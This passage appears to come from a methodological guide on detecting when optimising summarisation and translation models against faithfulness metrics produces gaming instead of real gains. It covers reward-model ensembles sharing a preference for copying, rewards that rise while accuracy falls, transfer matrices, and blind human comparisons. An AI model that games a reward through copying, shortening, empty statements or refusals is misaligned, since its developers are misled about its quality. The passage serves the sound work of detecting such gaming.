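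On Reddit posts, where the reward models predicted human preferences, training against the ensemble instead doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage they shared with the post. In the training data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more, so optimisation had greatly exaggerated both tendencies. Every member of the ensemble had learned them, so their agreement did not reveal the problem.

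In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on the mean of n similar reward models approaches the result of training on their average bias, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models tend to favour copying, adding more of them makes the outcome more predictable but does not reduce the copying. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a generator trained to solve school mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four language models as its reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

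Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence entails another, a task close to faithfulness checking. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, practically the same as its best member, while independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On another dataset, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators disagreed on many of the items, so some of these shared errors may be defensible answers.

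### Sums, votes, minimums and agreement filters

The three summaries in the first example show how the methods of combining scores differ:

| Method | Result with separate errors | Result with a shared preference for copying | What else it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or weighted sum | Selects the reworded summary | Selects the copied summary | A text with one very high score and mediocre others |
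| Vote | A tie | Selects the copied summary | An error that only a minority of the scores detect |
| Minimum | Selects the reworded summary | Selects the copied summary | Only errors that every score misses, but it rejects sound texts that one score underrates |
| Agreement filter on training pairs | Discards all three pairs | Trains the model to prefer the copied summary to the reworded one | Pairs that both scores label wrongly |

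Scores also need a common scale before being combined. Pernes and colleagues reported averages for BART on CNN/DailyMail of 43 for QuestEval and 95 for CTC consistency, so the minimum of the two raw scores would nearly always be QuestEval. In a sum, the score that varies most has the most influence. Standardising each score across the candidates for each document reduces both problems. Votes and agreement filters avoid them by using only the order in which each score ranks the candidates, but like DPO they ignore the size of the differences between candidates' scores.

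When scores are on comparable scales, the choice of rule for combining them seems to matter little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean performed best or nearly best in most settings, though more cautious rules did slightly better for some of the smaller reward models. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for selecting among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, using five evaluators. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, the minimum for 10.8% and the best single evaluator for 7.5%, and no rule differed reliably from the mean. This evidence is limited because the generator was very weak and the test covered only 120 problems. Kohli found that more elaborate ways of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

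Choosing scores with different weaknesses is more useful than refining the rule for combining them. With human ratings of several candidates per document, a developer can check for this by putting scores and ratings on the same scale, subtracting the rating from each score, and correlating the remaining errors. However, mistakes in the ratings enter every score's error and look like a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab show how to avoid this with two independent raters, by measuring one score's errors against the first rater and the other score's errors against the second, then calculating the covariance.

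*Copying Is Not Grounding* describes favouring copying as a general tendency of faithfulness metrics. If all the available scores have this bias, adding another one won't help. The combination then needs a term that measures something else, such as abstractiveness or coverage, or a reward that gives no credit for copied sentences.

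## Judging whether a reported gain is real

A rise in the target score doesn't show that quality has improved, even if a second faithfulness score rises too, because such scores can share biases. The checks below compare a system's outputs before and after optimisation, starting with the easiest to run. A reviewer can run all but the human comparison on released outputs. These checks don't replace tests of the score itself, which should be run before optimisation.

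### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each target score and a column for each measure. Each cell gives the change from the unoptimised system, so the diagonal holds the direct gains and the other cells show transfer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, define a cell as the *faithfulness gain transfer*:

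> δ(fᵢ, fⱼ) = fⱼ(c′) − fⱼ(c)

Here fᵢ is the target score, fⱼ is the measure, c is a text from the starting model and c′ is a text from the model trained towards fᵢ.

They studied a different kind of faithfulness, namely whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but the design works for any set of scores. Four of their scores edit the reasoning and measure how the probability of the answer changes. The edits cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, replace the reasoning with filler, or reword it. A fifth score removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model and checks whether the answer changes. The full matrix appears in a thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. These are the average changes on science questions, multiplied by 100, with the number of training runs out of six in which the measure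 rose:

| Target | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Filler | Reworded | Knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | +2.94 (6) | −0.44 (4) | +1.95 (5) | −0.24 (3) | +3.25 (6) |
| Mistake inserted | +2.27 (3) | +3.61 (5) | +1.32 (4) | −1.94 (0) | +1.01 (4) |
| Filler | +2.97 (5) | +1.07 (4) | +1.81 (5) | −0.25 (3) | +3.99 (6) |
| Reworded | +2.28 (6) | −0.52 (4) | +1.99 (4) | +0.90 (6) | +2.14 (6) |
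| Knowledge removed | +2.23 (6) | +0.29 (4) | +2.03 (6) | −1.88 (2) | +4.83 (6) |

Training towards the inserted-mistake score lowered the rewording score in all six runs. The inserted-mistake score is high when the answer changes after an edit, while the rewording score is high when it stays the same, so a model that became more sensitive to every edit would gain on the first and lose on the second. This probably explains the drop, which would not be visible if only the inserted-mistake score were reported.

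The number of runs that improved matters as well as the average change. In two of the rows with a negative average, four of six runs improved, but a few large falls outweighed the small gains.

Raw changes are hard to compare across measures that have different ranges. Dividing each change by the measure's standard deviation among the starting model's outputs puts the changes on one scale. Suppose average consistency over 500 articles rises from 80 to 83, and the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 10. The change is 0.3 standard deviations. If the article-by-article differences have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 8/√500 = 0.36 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.37 standard deviations.

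For measures with awkward distributions, a paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. It draws 500 articles at random with replacement, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Sun did this for two combinations of model and dataset, and in each, 43 of 50 intervals excluded zero. Two or three would do so by chance even if nothing had changed. The bootstrap captures only the variation from the choice of test items, so estimating the variation between training runs requires repeating the training.

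Anyone reading a transfer matrix should first check the diagonal, which shows whether optimising for a score raised that score. A change whose interval excludes zero may still be a fall. Sun fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on the texts that scored highest on the inserted-mistake measure, and the model's score on that measure fell by 0.099 (interval −0.153 to −0.034). DPO with the same target raised the score by 0.142 (0.035 to 0.307). The other cells in the fine-tuning row therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the target score rises.

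The matrix shows which measures moved but not why, so someone should also read the outputs with the largest gains. Sun read the top 20 for each of four scores. Eight questions appeared only in the inserted-mistake list, and in all eight, training had mainly condensed the reasoning, from an average of 899 characters to 730. For a summariser, reading the top outputs might reveal stock phrases or longer copied passages.

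### Choosing independent held-out scores

A held-out score is most informative when it shares no formula, training data or model family with the score being optimised. CTC relevance is not independent of CTC consistency, because its formula includes the consistency score, and a small MiniCheck model is not independent of a large one. The best evidence on how much this overlap matters comes from machine translation, where researchers have optimised many metrics and collected human ratings of the results.

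In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and chose among them with one metric at a time. With reference-free metrics, they kept the best-scoring translation (best-of-n). With reference-based metrics, they used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which scores each candidate against all the others as if they were references and keeps the one with the best average. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs. MetricX-QE and CometKiwi are reference-free, and chrF counts shared character sequences. Lower is better for MetricX.

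| Selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

In professional-style error ratings of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, selecting by a single neural metric did not generally beat ordinary decoding, and raters judged the MetricX-QE selections worse. Selecting with MetricX-QE raised XCOMET-XXL scores but lowered BLEURT scores, so whether it appeared to help would have depended on which of the two was held out. COMET22 also fell, although the related XCOMET-XXL rose, so a metric's name is only a rough guide to its independence. Reporting several held-out scores, including those that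 fell, is safer than choosing one.

In one example, the Chinese source says that a seller has not yet shipped an item and can send it in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Selecting translations by their average rank across a varied group of metrics avoided many such shared errors, and raters preferred the results to translations from ordinary decoding.

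Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. They found that its effect was milder when a metric only filtered the training data. They trained a small model on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. The filtered models did best on the metrics that had selected their data, but most other metrics also rose. With CometKiwi as the filter, even the overlap measure BLEU rose from 21.70 to 26.16. With MBR decoding by COMET, however, COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38 while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21.

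Scores for individual texts test a gain better than averages do. Pombal and colleagues plotted the change in COMET against that in chrF for each translation. When they replaced a model with a larger one, a known improvement, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they selected translations by COMET, this fell to about 63%, and translations whose chrF stayed the same still tended to gain on COMET. Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET similarly but less. The comparison with a known improvement is essential because a noisy held-out metric would also miss some real gains and produce a similar pattern.

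The same plot can also help correct the score. Pombal and colleagues trained a regression to predict the target metric from other metrics, using only systems that nobody had optimised against the target. Applied to an optimised system, the regression estimates what the target score would have been without interference. On translations with human ratings, the adjusted scores ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. A developer could do the same with faithfulness scores, but the regression can't remove a bias that all its inputs share.

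A language model judge's ratings can also rise while other metrics fall. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations, its rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 and the rating from another judge, InstructScore, rose slightly, but COMET and chrF fell. Using a second judge from another developer does not guarantee an independent check. Gehrmann found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89% of summaries, although each matched the human verdict only 70 to 74% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 60%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since the human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

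The problem has since affected the field's main competition, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that automatic rankings may favour systems that use re-ranking or MBR decoding. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reported that the system that automatic scores ranked first for all but one language pair was considerably worse than the top systems in human evaluation. For the next competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submission except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to exclude weak ones.

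### Comparing systems at equal copy share

Even scores with nothing else in common may reward copying, so a fair test of whether a system is more faithful is to compare it with an ordinary system that copies just as much.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built such a control for Gigaword, a collection of news sentences paired with headlines. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage, the percentage of the headline's words that occur in the source, and trained a BART model on each group. Three annotators judged each model's output for 200 articles:

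| Control model | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.25% | 71.83% |
| Second quarter | 60.57% | 79.50% |
| Third quarter | 73.64% | 86.67% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.94% | 89.17% |

Joining these points gives the *faithfulness-abstractiveness curve*, which shows how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of copying. A system's *effective faithfulness* is its distance above or below the curve.

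Loss Truncation, a training method that drops the examples a model finds hardest to predict, raised the share of faithful headlines from 83.33% to 87.17%. Coverage also rose, from 76.12% to 79.55%. The curve at that coverage is:

> 86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.78

The gain of 3.84 points therefore ends 0.6 points below the control. The same calculation for the other systems gives:

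| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Gain over baseline | Distance from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all training data | 76.1% | 83.3% | – | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | +3.8 | −0.6 |
| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | +3.0 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +0.8 | +2.5 |

A retrained FactCC model classifies the four control models' outputs as faithful or unfaithful, and the selector picks the least extractive output classified as faithful. The selector has the smallest gain over the baseline but the best result at equal coverage.

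On Gigaword, extra copying accounts for about 0.6 points of Loss Truncation's 3.8-point gain in faithfulness, because faithfulness in this part of the curve rises by only 0.19 points for each point of coverage. Most of the gain comes from closing the baseline's gap to the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from earlier methods came from copying more, but the Gigaword results support a narrower conclusion, that training on more extractive examples would have worked about as well. With 200 articles, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points, so a system 0.6 points below the curve is indistinguishable from one on it.

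Training control models takes time and requires references that vary in how much they copy. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoid both by changing how a single model decodes. For each copied passage of f words, they multiply the summary's probability by:

> 2^(−f²/h²)

With h = 4, copying a four-word passage halves the probability, and copying an eight-word passage divides it by 16. Using the inverse of this factor rewards copying instead. Decoding the same articles with several settings shows how faithful one model is at different levels of copying. These are the results for BART on CNN/DailyMail, with human judgements of 600 summaries per setting. MINT is the share of the wording that is new, and the last column is an adjusted score, (2 × faithfulness + MINT) / 3.

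| Setting | MINT | Judged faithful | ROUGE-L | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded, h = 2 | 9.7% | 94.8% | 37.9 | 66.5 |
| No constraint | 17.6% | 91.2% | 41.0 | 66.7 |
| Copying penalised, h = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% | 41.5 | 72.5 |
| Copying penalised, h = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 39.3 | 74.7 |

The adjusted score conveniently needs only one set of outputs, but it is a poor test of a faithfulness gain because it is highest for the setting where people found almost a quarter of the summaries unfaithful. Dreyer and colleagues also used a trend line to estimate each model's faithfulness at 50% MINT, which is a better comparison. Faithfulness at that level was 84.4% for BART trained on CNN/DailyMail and 56.7% for BART trained on XSum, so copying alone does not explain the difference between these models.

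To test an optimised summariser, a developer can take the model from before optimisation, adjust a copying reward during decoding until both systems copy equally, and then compare their faithfulness. If the model's word probabilities are unavailable, the developer can instead prompt it to quote more. A gain that disappears in this comparison may still be useful where readers want quotations, but the developer can get it with less effort by increasing copying directly.

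### Checking length, content and refusals

Authors should also check summaries for the shortcuts found in long answers. Making fewer claims can raise the share that the source supports, so they should report the number of supported claims as well as the share.

Four further measurements cover the other shortcuts:

- the length of each output, as a distribution as well as an average, because a few empty outputs can hide among normal ones;
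- the share of the source's important points that the output conveys, by a human or automatic count;
- for answers to questions, the share of supported sentences that are vacuous;
- the refusal rate, separately for questions that the passages do and don't answer.

The author should decide what changes are acceptable before looking at the results, because that choice can determine which method wins, as it did in the Authored-Sentence Credit experiments.

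An easy control is to take the starting model's outputs and delete every sentence that the checker rejects. If the shortened outputs are as faithful and informative as the optimised model's, training has achieved little more than deletion would.

### Interpreting a fall in ROUGE

A fall in ROUGE can mean that a summary lost important content, that it dropped unsupported details which happened to be in the reference, or that it says the same thing in other words. In the bridge story, suppose the starting model wrote the cost summary, which shares 11 of the 14 word pairs in the editor's version, including the unsupported £4 million. Three possible replacements all lower the overlap:

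| Replacement | Shared word pairs | Conveys the nine-month closure? | Reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cracks summary | 5 | Yes | All six lost pairs concern the unsupported cost |
| "A nine-month closure awaits the bridge on Harbour Street." | 1 | Yes | Loss of the unsupported cost, then different wording |
| The plaque summary | 0 | No | Loss of the main news |

ROUGE overlap may barely distinguish a reworded summary from a useless one. A fall in ROUGE could come from flawed references, lost content or different wording. To find the cause, a developer can first recompute ROUGE using only references that people have judged faithful to the source. If the fall disappears, flawed references caused it. If it remains, the developer can list the supported points in those references and count how many each system conveys in any wording. A lower count means lost content, while a steady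 count suggests different wording.

Comparing ROUGE recall with ROUGE precision also helps. Recall is the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the output's word sequences that appear in the reference. If recall falls while precision stays about the same, the output has probably become shorter. The baseline's decoding method needs to stay the same throughout, because beam search can give the baseline an unusually high ROUGE score.

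Low-quality references also occur outside XSum. In the translation study by Kovacs and colleagues, raters preferred the output of ordinary decoding to the human references in all six language pairs, and in the 2025 competition, human references were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. Less overlap with such references does not necessarily mean that the output is worse.

An unchanged ROUGE score is also weak evidence that summary quality has held steady. With the milder copying penalty, ROUGE-L on XSum stayed at 36.8, but people preferred the unconstrained summaries. They preferred the constrained summaries on CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-L rose by only half a point.

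### Running a blind human comparison

Automatic checks can expose gaming, but only human judgement can confirm that readers get better texts. Raters should see the source and both outputs in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. They should judge faithfulness separately from relevance and fluency. In Kovacs and colleagues' human ratings, selecting outputs by one metric often reduced fluency errors in widely used languages but increased accuracy errors for most language pairs. A single overall rating would have combined these effects.

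Small studies often can't distinguish a real preference from chance. In the human study of re-ranking on XSum, the two linguists' 60 faithfulness judgements on 30 articles favoured CLIFF in 16 cases and the re-ranker in 6, with 38 ties. A sign test ignores the ties and asks how often 22 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly:

> p = 2 × P(16 or more heads in 22 tosses) = 2 × 110,056 / 4,194,304 = 0.052

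This is at the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it assumes that all 60 judgements are independent, which they aren't, because both linguists read the same summaries. If the linguists had always agreed, the 22 preferences would have come from only 11 articles, split 8 to 3, and p would be 0.23. They agreed only some of the time, so the totals alone don't determine the right value. A proper test first combines the judgements for each article and then counts articles.

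With ties included, the net preference for CLIFF is (16 − 6)/60, or 17 percentage points. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 31 points. If the two linguists' judgements of the same article have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to about −1 to 35 points, so the data are compatible with either a large advantage or none.

How many documents are enough depends on how often raters have a preference and how lopsided those preferences are. The table gives approximate sizes for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 0.05 level, with one rating per document and 60% ties:

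| Share of preferences for the better system | Preferences needed | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 50 |
| 70% | 47 | 118 |
| 60% | 194 | 485 |

If raters judge each output as faithful or not, detecting a rise in the share of faithful outputs from 40% to 50% takes about 385 outputs per system when the systems summarise different documents. Using the same documents for both systems usually reduces this number.

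More documents are a better use of money than more raters per document. If two ratings of the same document have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as 1.33 independent ratings, so 30 documents with two raters each provide about as much as 40 documents with one. Some documents still need two raters to measure agreement. Kovacs and colleagues used one rater per passage and had that person rate every system's translation of it, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one system. They acknowledge that this leaves the reliability of the ratings unknown.

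The author should also name the main comparison in advance. A study with five systems has ten pairs to compare, and comparing each pair on three qualities takes 30 tests. One or two of those would probably reach p < 0.05 even if all five systems were equally good.

### Matching results to a diagnosis

The human comparison is the strongest evidence, but the other checks are needed to explain its result. A system can show different patterns for different qualities, such as a real gain in faithfulness and a loss of detail, so each quality needs its own diagnosis. In the table, "held-out measures" means independent scores of the quality in question, compared at equal copy share.

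| Target score | Held-out measures | Length, content and refusals | Blind human comparison | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise by a similar number of standard deviations | Steady or better | Clear improvement | Real gain | Report the size of the human improvement |
| Rises | Rise much less, or stay flat | Steady | Small improvement or none | Shortfall: the score is noisy or measures the quality weakly | Improve the score before optimising harder |
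| Rises | Flat or falling, or rising only through a shared bias | More copying, fewer points, empty statements or more refusals | No improvement, or a decline | Gaming | Change the reward or stop optimising earlier |
| Flat or falling | Any pattern | Any pattern | Any pattern | Failed optimiser | Check the candidates, training pairs and settings; draw no conclusion about transfer |
| Rises | Mixed | Mixed | Interval includes both a useful gain and a loss | Undecided | Rate more documents |
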